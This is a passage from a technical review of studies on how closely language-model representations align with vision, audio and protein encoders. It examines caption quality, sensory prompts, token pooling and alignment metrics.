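| DOCCI, cut to about 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 |

On the original DOCCI captions, the correlation with ARC was even stronger, at 0.73, but there was no significant correlation with GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC require knowledge about the world that vision models may represent in a similar way, and that arithmetic depends less on that knowledge. Alignment with a vision model is therefore not a general measure of a language model's capability.

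The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a positive r and a negative R² can both be correct. If alignment is still rising among newer models but more slowly than the old line predicts, r will be positive but R² may be negative. Herbst and colleagues also pooled older models, such as the BLOOMZ family, with recent ones. A contrast between weak old models and strong new ones can produce a positive correlation even if the newest models have stopped improving. Herbst and colleagues regard their own WIT result as consistent with that of Koepke and colleagues.

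Twenty-one models are also too few to establish whether the trend is stronger on DOCCI. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66, and from about 0.04 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46. These intervals overlap heavily, and the true uncertainty is greater because models from the same family are not independent. There is good evidence for a positive trend on DOCCI, but weaker evidence that captions cause the difference between datasets.

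### Informative text and long text

The shortened DOCCI captions give the most useful comparison because the images stay the same. Shortening the captions lowered the alignment scores but preserved most of their correlation with MMLU. Length therefore affects how well a given language model's representations align with the encoder's, but it does not seem to determine whether stronger models align better than weaker ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that this trend appears only when the text is clean and visually informative.

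Wikipedia captions often give little detail about their images. In the larger WIT collection that Koepke and colleagues sampled from, 2,716 images have the caption "coat of arms" and 2,361 have "Town hall". With captions this bare, a stronger model has little room to do better than a weaker one. Koepke and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a flat trend they found with short audio captions.

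Gemini's descriptions of the WIT images provide more direct evidence. All of them, including the single sentences of fewer than 15 words, gave higher agreement with DINOv2 than the images' original captions did. Language models of different families also agreed less with one another on the original captions (an RSA of 0.75) than on Gemini's descriptions.

Results from MS-COCO, whose captions are short but describe the image, fit this account. Herbst and colleagues measured the agreement between image and text vectors from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which handles both kinds of data. Mutual kNN was 0.22 on WIT, 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI, so most of DOCCI's gain over WIT also appeared with COCO's short captions. However, the collections contain different images, and some sets of images may be easier to match than others.

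He et al. altered the captions but not the images. Scrambling the word order, which leaves the length unchanged, sharply lowered the score for predicting language vectors from image vectors. Keeping only the nouns, or only the nouns and verbs, lowered it moderately. None of these changes lowered the score for predicting image vectors from language vectors. The lower scores may therefore mean that odd text produces language vectors that are hard to predict, not that the vectors have lost information about the image. They also ranked each image's captions by how well CLIP matched them to it, and the better matches gave higher scores in both directions.

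CC3M fits this account less well. A model wrote its captions to describe the images, yet the correlation with MMLU was weaker than on WIT. Herbst and colleagues call the CC3M and WIT captions short and noisy, but the shortened DOCCI captions are also short and machine-written, and the correlation was more than twice as strong with them. This may be because they were derived from careful human descriptions, or because the images differ. Repeating the 55-model comparison on the WIT images with Gemini's captions would separate these possibilities, because only the text would change.

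## What happens when the model writes the description itself

In the experiments with longer captions, people or another model supplied the extra detail. A language model can also write more about an item on its own, and that text becomes part of its context. The model never receives the image, so any detail it adds must come from the caption or its training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether such text also brings a language model into closer agreement with an encoder. In 2026, they tracked this agreement token by token as the text grew.

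### Three prompts

The 2025 experiments used Qwen3 models in six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, and the main comparison of prompts used the largest. Wang and colleagues put one of three prompts before each caption. Two were *sensory prompts*. SEE told the model to imagine what the thing described would look like, and HEAR told it to imagine what the thing would sound like. The third prompt, called "no cue", named no sense. The model then wrote 128 tokens, or about 100 words.

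One caption describes a baseball batter, catcher and umpire waiting for a pitch. After the SEE prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote about the batter's stance and the catcher's helmet, chest protector and knee pads. After the HEAR prompt, it wrote about the crowd, the batter's breathing and a bat tapping the plate.

The no-cue prompt was less neutral than its name suggests. For the same caption, the model first wrote that the user wanted it to imagine a scenario, then set out to "visualize the setup". The word "imagine" isn't in the caption, so it probably came from the prompt. It may have favoured visual language even without a sensory cue, which would make the no-cue text a harder baseline for SEE and an easier one for HEAR.

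All three texts read like notes for an answer. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it replies, and it often reaches the 128-token limit before starting the reply. The first sentence of the SEE text about baseball restates the request, and the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the umpire. The hidden states therefore come largely from a model preparing to describe a scene.

### From a continuation to one vector

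Suppose that the prompt and caption together have m tokens, that the model writes T more, and that it has L layers. Let h(i, ℓ) be the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ. The *prompt representation* of a caption is the average over the tokens that the model received:

z_prompt = (1/(Lm)) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ h(i, ℓ), for i from 1 to m

The *generative representation* is the average over the tokens that it wrote:

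z_gen = (1/(LT)) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ h(i, ℓ), for i from m + 1 to m + T

Wang and colleagues divide the second sum by L(m + T) instead of LT. This does not change their score, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. The second average excludes the caption's tokens, but they still affect it because every later hidden state depends on them.

Averaging over layers makes sense because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vectors at successive layers share the same coordinates and much of their content. The prompt representation needs only one pass through the network. The generative representation takes more compute, because writing 128 tokens requires a further pass for nearly every token.

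Wang and colleagues compared these vectors with those from DINOv2 or BEATs using mutual kNN with k = 10. The main tests used 1,024 pairs from WIT and 975 from AudioCaps. The error bars came from resampling the pairs 1,000 times, so they reflect the choice of pairs but not the wording of the prompt or the random choices the model makes as it writes.

### Agreement with and without a cue

Even with no cue, the generative representation agreed better with the encoders than the prompt representation did. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including Huh and colleagues', underestimated how much structure language models share with encoders because it used only a single pass.

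That conclusion holds when the model and pooling method are fixed, but generation has not produced unusually high scores. In the 2026 experiments, the generative representation of Qwen3-14B reached a mutual kNN of 0.15 with DINOv2 on WIT. Huh and colleagues had reached 0.16 from captions alone with the best pair of models they tested. They took the highest score across many pairs of layers, so the two figures do not show which method is better. Searching all layers for both kinds of representation in the same model would give a fairer comparison.

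With 128 tokens from Qwen3-32B, the SEE prompt gave higher agreement with DINOv2 and lower agreement with BEATs than no cue did. The HEAR prompt did the reverse. If a cue only made the model write better or more relevant text, both scores should have risen. The fall in one score is therefore stronger evidence than the rise in the other that the cues do more than improve the text.

However, this contrast depends on the length of the text. With 256 tokens, Qwen3-32B agreed better with both encoders under either cue than without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that things that make sounds also have a characteristic look, so describing a barking dog's appearance also helps to place its sound. The fall at 128 tokens may then come partly from lack of space, since a model that uses 100 words on how a scene looks has few left for how it sounds.

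In the prompt representation, adding either cue lowered the agreement relative to the no-cue prompt, possibly because of how the vectors are averaged. The instruction comes before the caption, so its tokens have the same hidden states for every caption. Including them in the average moves all the vectors towards one point, and moves those of short captions the most. A ten-token instruction makes up half the average for a ten-token caption but only a tenth for a 90-token caption. Captions could then become neighbours because they have similar lengths. The generative representation avoids this problem because all its tokens come after the caption.

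Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with the language models Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, and added the vision encoders CLIP, ViT-MAE and ViT-MSN. The two ViT encoders learn from images without captions. They found similar trends with all of these models. CLIP agreed best with the language models, as one would expect because it was trained on captions.

### Captions that gained and captions that lost

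Wang and colleagues picked out individual captions whose neighbours changed most. These are three of them, with some of their nearest captions in Qwen3's representation:

| Caption | Neighbours with no cue | Neighbours with SEE | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasi goreng Pattaya | A Thai dish, a Sri Lankan skink, a cultural centre in South Korea | Filled pancakes with blackberries, spaghetti with pulled pork | Rose |
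| *Nomius pygmaeus*, the stinking beetle | The same skink, a buttercup, an English abbey | A hoverfly, a spider, a winged ant | Rose |
| MOLA map of Suess | A map of a Martian crater, troughs and streaks on Mars, a mountain peak | A different mountain, "Grotheer in 2018", "Daggett in 1984" | Fell |

Besides naming the fried-rice dish, the full caption describes it as fried rice in a pouch of omelette, from Pattaya in Thailand and common in four countries. The model wrote mostly about the places when it had no cue, and mostly about the food with SEE. The SEE text mentioned the rice and omelette and added some likely ingredients, such as soy sauce, shrimp and chicken. Much of the change in this example therefore came from selecting among facts already in the caption.

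The beetle is a better example of added knowledge. Its long caption covers the insect's smell, its attraction to lights, its range and a village that people once evacuated because of the odour, but doesn't describe what the insect looks like. The SEE text that Qwen3 generated mentions this gap and draws on general facts about beetles to describe a small, perhaps dark insect with a hard outer shell. That was enough to bring the beetle's representation close to those of other small invertebrates.

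Wang and colleagues attribute the skink's place beside the fried rice to the text's emphasis on geography and culture. This explanation is uncertain, because the skink was also a neighbour of the beetle, whose caption mentions only Europe and North America. Some vectors may lie close to many others regardless of topic.

The SEE cue made the result worse for the Martian map. MOLA is the Mars Orbiter Laser Altimeter, which measured the height of the planet's surface from orbit. With no cue, Qwen3 identified the instrument and explained how it worked. With SEE, it kept generating guesses about what "Suess" might be, including Narnia, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and Dr. Seuss, and the resulting vector lost its Martian neighbours. Each text was a single random sample, so another sample with SEE might have identified the instrument.

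### Turning a visual text into an auditory one

If the content of the text drives the effect, rewriting the text should shift the agreement even though the caption stays the same. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite the 128-token texts it had written after the SEE and HEAR prompts, describing the visual texts in terms of sound and the auditory texts in terms of sight.

Rewriting visual texts to describe sounds increased the agreement between the language model's representations and the audio encoder's, and reduced their agreement with the vision encoder's. Rewriting auditory texts to describe sights had the opposite effect. In the baseball example, the sight of a batter adjusting his grip became the creak of leather. When the rewrite went from sound to sight, a text about breathing and equipment noises became one about coiled muscles and an umpire with one hand raised.

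The second change is more surprising. Rewriting the auditory text as sight restored agreement with the vision encoder, even though the auditory text may have dropped visual details that were in the caption. The model can evidently infer a plausible appearance from a description of sounds, much as it inferred the beetle's appearance. The rewritten texts also open directly on the scene and leave out the originals' notes about what the user wants. This difference in form could raise or lower agreement in general, but it cannot easily explain why the two rewritings moved it in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues also removed sensory words and added random ones, and those edits bear on why the score rises.

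Another check used the model's written text instead of its hidden states. Qwen3-32B wrote one sentence about each caption, describing either its visual scene or its sound, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from that sentence. Wang and colleagues then compared the picture with the original image using DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Sentences about the visual scene produced pictures closer to the original. But these sentences often stayed close to the caption, while those about sound replaced visual details with things like lapping waves and seagulls. The comparison therefore shows that asking the model to describe sound loses visual information, but it doesn't show whether asking it to describe the visual scene adds any.

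### The wording of the instruction

The effect does not depend on the word "imagine". Wang and colleagues tried ten verbs, including "describe", "explain", "consider" and "write", and found the same overall pattern with somewhat different scores. "Describe" could give higher agreement than "imagine". It also seemed to favour vision less, since the vectors for the no-cue texts lay more evenly between those for SEE and HEAR.

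The form of the sentence mattered more than the verb. Agreement was much lower when the prompt was a statement that some people imagined seeing the thing than when it was an instruction to imagine seeing it. Both versions contain the idea of seeing, so that idea alone isn't enough. The Qwen3 models have learned to follow instructions, and the gain seems to depend on the model following this one and writing about how the thing looks. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the instruction with a random sentence from the DCI captions.

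These results make it less likely that the word "see" switches on a special visual state, because a plain request for a description does as well or better. They also suggest that larger gains are possible, as nobody has searched systematically for the best wording. Such a search would take a lot of compute, since each candidate prompt requires generating a new text for every caption.

### Longer texts and larger models

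In texts of 32 or 64 tokens, the models often did little more than restate the request. Agreement with both encoders rose as the texts grew to 256 tokens (roughly 190 words). At 512 tokens it sometimes fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to drift away from the caption. In a long SEE text about the baseball scene, for example, Qwen3-32B described the players and the field, then moved on to camera angles and close-ups.

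Koepke and colleagues found that longer descriptions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and the 256-token texts fall within that range. The two limits may have different causes. Koepke's descriptions came from a model that was given the image, so their extra details were probably mostly correct. Once a language model has written everything it can infer from a caption, it must repeat itself, change the subject or guess.

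Larger models agreed better with DINOv2 after the SEE prompt and with BEATs after the HEAR prompt. Wang and colleagues also examined how far apart the two prompts push a model's vectors. They averaged all the SEE vectors and all the HEAR vectors, and drew an axis from one average to the other:

v = (μ_SEE − μ_HEAR) / ‖μ_SEE − μ_HEAR‖

The position of a caption's vector x on this axis is the inner product x · v. The table gives two measures of how well these positions separate the prompts. Cohen's d is the distance between the average SEE and HEAR positions divided by the spread within each group. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen SEE vector lies further towards the SEE end than a randomly chosen HEAR vector, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 complete separation.

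| Model | WIT, Cohen's d | WIT, AUROC | AudioCaps, Cohen's d | AudioCaps, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.95 | 0.92 | 3.14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.13 | 0.94 | 3.10 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.34 | 0.96 | 4.11 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.65 | 0.97 | 4.52 | 1.00 |

The separation is already large in the 4B model and generally grows with size. But it is measured only on the language model's own vectors, and two sets of texts about different things would be easy to tell apart even if neither set's vectors aligned with an encoder's. The figures may also be somewhat too high, because the axis was tested on the same vectors used to draw it. Drawing it from half the captions and testing it on the rest would remove this bias.

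The smaller models seem to default to sight. Their no-cue vectors resembled the SEE vectors, even for captions of sounds, while in larger models the no-cue vectors moved closer to the HEAR vectors. The resemblance to SEE could come from the models themselves or from the word "imagine", so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with "describe". The no-cue vectors were still closer to the SEE vectors. For Qwen3-32B on AudioCaps, the no-cue vectors differed from both the SEE and HEAR vectors, a result that Wang and colleagues consider preliminary.

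### Every layer shows the effect

A language model's last layer supplies the probabilities of the next word, so a cue might only make visual words more likely there, without changing earlier layers. To test this, Wang and colleagues scored each layer separately on WIT and AudioCaps, and found the same pattern for the SEE and HEAR cues throughout the network.

This rules out an effect confined to the output, but it doesn't show that the cue changes how the model processes a given text. Once the model has written "helmet" and "chest protector", every layer processes those words, so even the lowest layers are representing different text. The same words written by a person might have produced much the same scores.

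### Averaging over the tokens

The 2025 study averaged over all the written tokens without comparing this with other ways of reducing them to one vector. Wang and colleagues addressed this in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They mainly used Qwen3-14B, with written reasoning turned on, and gave it the SEE prompt. They took hidden states only from the final layer and scored them with debiased CKA.

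On 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, the average hidden state over the 128 tokens the model wrote had an alignment score of 0.410 with DINOv2, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt tokens. Wang and colleagues find the gap surprising because both averages come from the same caption. They argue that writing makes the caption's content easier to recover from the hidden states.

Measuring the prompt at the final layer puts it at a disadvantage, which accounts for part of the gap. The prompt also contained the SEE instruction, which had lowered agreement in a single pass in the 2025 experiments. A caption without the instruction, scored at its best layer, would be a stronger baseline. But the generative representation also scored higher in 2025, when both kinds of vector were averages over all layers and neither prompt had a cue, so the choice of layer and the instruction are unlikely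 to explain the whole gap.

Averaging beat the other ways of combining the written tokens:

| Vector taken from the written tokens | Debiased CKA | Mutual kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Largest value of each coordinate | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Average weighted by the model's attention | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Best single token | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A language model uses *attention* to weigh earlier tokens when it computes a new hidden state. The best single token scored well below the plain average, even though Wang and colleagues chose its position by looking at the scores, which biased the comparison in its favor.

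A bad choice removes the benefit of writing. In a further test, Wang and colleagues counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 were also among the ten nearest captions. They also recorded how far down the list of nearest captions the first match appeared.

| Vector | Share of the ten neighbours | Median position of the first match |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the written tokens | 0.121 | 7 |
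| Average over the caption | 0.078 | 12 |
| Last token of the caption | 0.062 | 19 |
| Last written token | 0.029 | 39 |

A random order would put the first match at about position 68. The last written token does better than that, but much worse than the caption alone. This token, the 128th, falls at an arbitrary point in each text (one sample ends on the word "Now"), and its hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word.

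The shares in the second table should equal mutual kNN with k = 10, but the average over the written tokens scores 0.121 here and 0.154 in the comparison of pooling methods, which may be because the vectors were prepared differently. Within this test, writing raises the share of matching neighbours by about 55%, whereas debiased CKA more than doubled. The apparent size of the benefit therefore depends on both the score and the baseline.

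Averaging the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens did about as well as using the best individual tokens near its end. The hidden state at a caption's first word is computed without the rest of the caption, whereas every token the model writes comes after the complete caption.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether one part of the text was responsible for the gain. They averaged the first, middle and final thirds separately, giving vectors h₁, h₂ and h₃, and formed mixtures

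h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃,

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. They tried 210 sets of weights. Mixtures of all three parts agreed better with DINOv2 than any third did alone, and the same was true when they divided each third into smaller pieces. They take this to mean that different parts of a text carry complementary information. On DCI, which has captions for separate regions of an image, mixing the vectors from texts about three regions also beat using any one of them. Here the complementary information is easy to identify, since each text covers a different part of the picture.

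### Stability across random seeds

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different texts. A number called the *random seed* determines these choices. Wang and colleagues repeated the generation with five seeds and measured the score along the text. Its standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.0048 and never exceeded 0.0096. The gap of 0.226 between the written tokens and the prompt is more than twenty times that maximum.

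This stability applies to the score for all 1,024 captions together. A single caption can still do well with one seed and badly with another, as long as such changes cancel out over the collection. Some evidence suggests that the texts vary in useful ways, because mixing the vectors from three seeds gave higher agreement than any one seed. For the Martian map, averaging over several attempts might therefore have reduced the influence of one that brought in Narnia.

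### Preamble, repetition, recall and description

Wang and colleagues also computed the agreement at every position in the text and found that it changed in a regular order. They distinguish four phases, in which the model opens with a generic preamble, repeats the prompt, recalls knowledge from its training and then responds to the particular caption.

One example is the caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down". Qwen3-14B began with a remark about the user's request and repeated the caption. It then wrote that it would recall facts about Poolbeg, and described it as a power station in Dublin that was probably gas-fired and had probably closed in 2017. It did not mention a chimney, a wall or a colour in its 128 tokens. The later part of such a text is specific to its caption but may not describe anything visual.

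Agreement with DINOv2 generally rose as the text turned to the caption's content, but it was already relatively high for some of the earliest tokens, whose words were generic. When the caption is about power stations, an opening "Okay" does not mention them, but its hidden state comes after the whole caption and can carry information about it. For the same reason, agreement can change before the words do. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by inserting a stock phrase about recalling.

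The phases are visible partly because Qwen3 begins its texts in such a regular way. The score at position 20 compares the 20th token of all 1,024 texts, so a phase appears only if most texts reach it at about the same point. A model with more varied openings could go through the same phases in each text and still produce a smooth curve.

### Where the two studies differ

In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that averaging over layers often beat any single layer, and suggested that it smooths out noise peculiar to each layer. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that averaging only matched the best single layer, which was usually a later one, and that mixing vectors from different parts of the network did not help either.

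The change of score may explain the disagreement. Removing a little noise can change many lists of ten neighbours, but adjacent layers largely share the broad differences that dominate debiased CKA. The 2026 study's clipping and its pooling of DINOv2's vectors could also matter. Computing both scores at each layer from the same vectors would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the measurement.

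They also differ on long texts. In the 2025 tests, agreement sometimes fell at 512 tokens, whereas in the 2026 tests it kept improving in several models as more tokens were averaged, up to 512. The later tests included models such as OLMo3-7B-Think and gpt-oss-20b, which may stay on the subject for longer. Drifting off the subject may also change a caption's closest neighbours, which would affect mutual kNN, without changing the broad arrangement that CKA measures.

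## Sounds, proteins and other kinds of data

People have names for most of what a photograph shows, but fewer words for the timbre of a sound or the way a protein folds. Sounds and proteins are therefore a harder test than images of whether text in the context can move a language model's representations closer to an encoder's.

### Sound encoders with and without labels

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used 975 clips from each of two sound collections, AudioCaps and Clotho, with one caption per clip. The HEAR prompt raised the language models' agreement with BEATs, an effect in the same direction as the one for images. But their agreement was lower with audio encoders than with vision encoders. The difference in sample size can't explain this gap, because the chance level is almost the same for 975 clips as for 1,024 images.

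Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs may mostly learn acoustic patterns such as frequency, rhythm and timbre, while DINOv2 learns about objects and scenes, which are easier to put into words. Two clips captioned "a dog barks" could then have very different BEATs representations if one dog is a terrier and the other a mastiff.

Comparing several audio encoders supports this explanation:

| Encoder | Training material | Agreement with language models |
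|---|---|---|
| BEATs, Audio-MAE, EAT | Sounds alone | Weaker, with similar trends |
| BEATs+ | Sounds, then AudioSet's labels for them | Much higher than BEATs |
| CLAP | Sounds paired with text | Highest |

The language model's vectors are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the encoders. Training on labels teaches an encoder to place clips together when people would give them the same name. A language model also groups texts by such names, so part of the high score for BEATs+ probably reflects human naming in both models. The same concern applies to CLIP and ResNet152 among the vision models. The lower score with BEATs is better evidence that text captures how sounds relate to one another as sounds.

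Labels might also help in a less circular way, by strengthening information about what made a sound that BEATs may already represent but give little weight. One could test this by fine-tuning BEATs on categories that have little to do with names, such as bands of loudness. If agreement rose as much as it did with AudioSet's labels, human naming would not be the main cause.

AudioCaps also favours BEATs+, because its clips come from AudioSet and the encoder's training may have included the labels of some test clips. Clotho is the cleaner test because its clips come from elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues describe the results for the two collections together.

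### Stronger language models and sound

Koepke and colleagues found no clear tendency for stronger language models to agree better with the audio encoder Dasheng. In a gallery of about 1,000 items from the LAION-Audio collection, agreement stayed essentially flat as language model performance increased. For video, it rose slightly. They suspect that the audio captions were too terse, and they note that they tested fewer models and smaller galleries than for images.

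An encoder that organises clips by their acoustics could produce the same flat line, because even a very good language model could not recover a sound's timbre from a caption that doesn't mention it. Repeating the test with fuller captions, and then with an encoder trained on labels, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A difference in method may explain why Koepke and colleagues found a flat line, while larger Qwen3 models agreed better with BEATs after the HEAR prompt. Koepke and colleagues gave each model a finished caption, whereas the Qwen3 models wrote their own descriptions. A larger model may know more about what a scene sounds like, but this knowledge can affect the score only if the prompt gets the model to use it. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different encoders and clips.

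### Audio tokens inside a multimodal model

Some recent language models take in sound directly, so researchers can test whether the surrounding text changes how they represent a recording. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studies two such models, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, neither of which has a separate audio encoder. Gemma-4 12B cuts a recording into 40-millisecond windows, applies one linear map to each window, and passes the resulting tokens through the same 48 layers that process text.

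The researchers gave each model 1,000 speech recordings, each with the same unrelated text and an image of a black-to-white gradient. They then replaced the text with an instruction to transcribe the speech or identify its emotion, replaced the gradient with a photograph, or did both. They used CKA to compare the audio tokens' hidden states at every layer before and after the change.

In Gemma-4 12B, the score stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 and then gradually fell. Image tokens showed much the same pattern when the researchers gave 797 photographs a matching caption, a wrong caption or none. The first dozen layers thus work like a built-in encoder that is largely unaffected by the other inputs. In further measurements that support this, the audio tokens' similarity to speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and to words at layer 9, while their similarity to the meaning of whole sentences grew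 from layer 10 onwards.

In Gemma-4 12B, the audio tokens come from the same recording each time, and the text can influence them only through attention. In the text-only experiments, by contrast, the words the model wrote changed with the prompt.

Harwath and colleagues compared the model with itself, so the drop in CKA after layer 12 shows that the audio representations changed, but not that they moved closer to those of a separate encoder. The representations may also have changed earlier, where the score was high, because CKA can miss changes in directions with little variance.

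A second experiment tested whether the early layers needed to combine the inputs. It used OmniBench, whose 1,142 questions each require both an image and a sound. The researchers processed the image, sound and question separately up to a chosen layer, then joined them for the remaining layers. Gemma-4 12B kept roughly its normal accuracy of 40.4% when the inputs were joined at layer 12 or earlier. Joining them later lowered its accuracy, eventually to the chance level of 25%.

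In Inkling-Small, the audio tokens hardly changed with the context until the last layer, yet joining the inputs late lowered the model's accuracy from 43.8% to about 37%. The tokens that mark the boundaries between inputs changed sharply after layer 12, which suggests that they carry much of the combined information. A model may therefore use the accompanying text even when its audio representation is stable, because the effect may appear in other tokens.

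### Proteins from their names

Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 entries from UniProt and gave Qwen3-14B only the proteins' names. The prompt asked for a thorough summary of each protein, including its gene, family, molecular weight, structural domains, function, binding sites and interactions. The model wrote 128 tokens about each protein. ESM-3, the reference encoder, received the proteins' structures. They again used debiased CKA to compare the two models' representations.

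As with images, mixtures of the first, middle and final thirds of each text agreed better with the encoder than any third did alone. Wang and colleagues show the protein scores only in a plot. They compare parts of the written text with each other, so their results don't show how much the writing improved agreement over the name itself, which is the most important question for context-induced alignment.

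A protein's name can contribute information through the meaning of its words and through the facts it leads the model to recall. One of the names was "Human sigma alcohol dehydrogenase", from which anyone who knows the vocabulary can infer that the protein occurs in humans and removes hydrogen from alcohols. Qwen3 also wrote that the classical alcohol dehydrogenases are found in the liver and that their genes include ADH1A, ADH1B and ADH1C. Neither the liver nor these genes appear in the name, so the model must have recalled them from its training. It then wrote that the sigma form might belong to a different family. The published excerpt ends before any mention of domains or binding sites.

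These facts can help the model arrange proteins as ESM-3 does, even though none of them gives the position of any atom. Members of a protein family usually have similar structures, so a text that identifies the family may let the model place a protein near its structural relatives, even if it knows nothing about how the chain folds. General knowledge of this kind also helped in the stinking beetle example.

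A simple control would be to measure how similar proteins are by the words their names share. If this measure agreed with ESM-3 almost as well as Qwen3's texts did, the names themselves would explain most of the result. Testing proteins whose names describe very little could isolate recall. The name p53, for example, refers only to the protein's apparent mass, so a model that responds by writing about tumours must have learned the connection in training.

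Wang and colleagues also found that mixtures did best on mathematics problems and science questions. The reference in those tests came from the text of the correct solutions, so the result does not measure agreement with another kind of data.

### Textual context and protein families

Text can also separate protein families in a language model's representations, which can be measured without comparing them to an encoder's. In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do better with a protein's amino-acid sequence or with a written account of what other software found in it. One tool identified known domains in the sequence. Another, BLASTp, searched a database for similar proteins and supplied notes on their functions. If neither found anything, a third tool wrote a description.

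The models answered questions about each protein's function, pathway and location in the cell, and another language model graded the answers out of 100:

| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and context | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.33 | 84.03 | 86.15 |
| Evolla | 59.93 | 70.53 | 74.02 |
| NatureLM | 6.82 | 38.86 | 39.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.77 | 86.03 | 84.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.25 | 86.98 | 87.19 |
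| GPT-5 | 39.83 | 76.45 | 75.76 |

Context helped every model a great deal. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that adding the sequence consistently makes answers worse, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better when the sequence was included.

To examine the representations, they first grouped the proteins by sequence, using a threshold of 50% identity. They then clustered each model's output vectors and compared the clusters with these groups using the *adjusted Rand index*:

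ARI = (R − c) / (1 − c)

Here R is the share of protein pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and c is the value of R expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. NatureLM and Intern-S1, which process sequences as text, scored 0.492 and 0.690. In a summary chart, Evolla, which has a protein encoder, scores about 0.81 and the textual context about 0.96.

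This measures cluster quality. A representation could separate the families perfectly and still differ from ESM-3's in which families it places close together, or in how it arranges proteins within a family. A separate text-embedding model produced the vectors for the context, so the comparison also changes more than the context. The 0.96 therefore doesn't show that adding text changed the representations of the models that processed the sequences.

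The test also favours the context, because BLASTp finds related proteins by comparing sequences and the researchers defined the correct groups by comparing sequences too. Two proteins with very similar sequences will often match the same database entry and receive nearly the same text, so some of the near-perfect separation comes from how the text was made.

Zhuang and colleagues sampled about 100 proteins for each year of first publication from 1995 to 2024. They found that the context worked slightly less well for recent proteins, which have fewer well-studied relatives in the database. A model given only a protein's name should face a similar problem, since it can draw only on what people had written before its training.

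### Molecules and materials

The evidence for convergence among scientific models comes from comparing different models without changing the context. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* covers 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Its main measure is Huh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour version of CKA.

Some of the small-molecule models take SMILES strings, which represent a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Others take the positions of the atoms. The two kinds of model agreed more closely than any language and vision models that Huh and colleagues had compared. The molecules were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string conveys most of the information in the atomic positions. The two inputs are therefore close to the one-to-one pairing that Huh and colleagues assumed in their proof.

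General language models given SMILES strings agreed strongly with the specialised string models, and agreed with the atomic models about as well as the specialised string models did. Adding a written description of each molecule to the string could test for context-induced alignment.

Materials models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model, UMA Medium. Huh and colleagues reported a similar trend for language and vision, but this result is weaker evidence of a shared representation of reality because the materials models learn to predict the same quantity and often train on the same data. Training data strongly influenced similarity. One version of the model MACE, trained on small molecules, differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including another version of MACE with a very similar design.

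When models trained mainly on materials received molecules unlike their training data, their representations were less alike in which molecules they placed close together but more alike in their overall arrangement. Nearly all the models had collapsed to representations that held little information, and their errors in predicting energy tended to be larger. Much of the similarity in this case came from distinctions that none of the models made.

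## Why added text raises the score

Added text could raise alignment for several reasons, and most of the experiments are consistent with more than one. The score is mainly evidence about the texts a model writes if the gain comes from the words themselves, but it is evidence about the model's internal states if the gain comes from a change in how the model processes a caption.

### Five explanations

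In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed that a language model is implicitly uncertain about what kind of evidence lay behind a text. Someone who writes that a dog barked at the postman may have seen it, heard it or read about it. One way to make the idea exact is to treat the model's prediction as a mixture:

P(next word | text) = Σₑ P(e | text) · P(next word | text, e)

Here e is a kind of evidence, such as sight, sound or hearsay. Telling the model to imagine seeing the scene raises P(sight | text), so the model continues the text as if someone had seen the scene.

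A simpler explanation may be that the new text includes visual details missing from the caption. Qwen3's text mentions a helmet and knee pads, which the baseball caption leaves out, and those words could help any model that processed them.

The text might also clarify what kind of thing the item is, without adding anything useful about that particular item. For example, several sentences about beetles after a Latin species name would bring the species' vector closer to those of other beetles, even if the details about colour were wrong.

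Averaging could raise the score too. Each hidden state holds some information about the item and a good deal about one particular word, which acts as noise. If the noise has variance σ² at each token and correlation ρ between any two tokens, an average over T tokens has noise variance

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/T ).

With 128 tokens the second term almost vanishes, but averaging doesn't remove noise common to the whole text, as when the text is mostly about Narnia.

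Finally, the model may just be following an instruction. Developers train models such as Qwen3 to do what users ask, so when a user asks what something looks like, the model describes it.

These explanations can all be true at once because they concern different steps. The instruction affects what the model writes, the words affect the hidden states, and averaging turns those states into one vector. But each leads to different expectations:

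| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Inferred evidence | The same words give different hidden states after different cues, and naming the wrong sense lowers the score |
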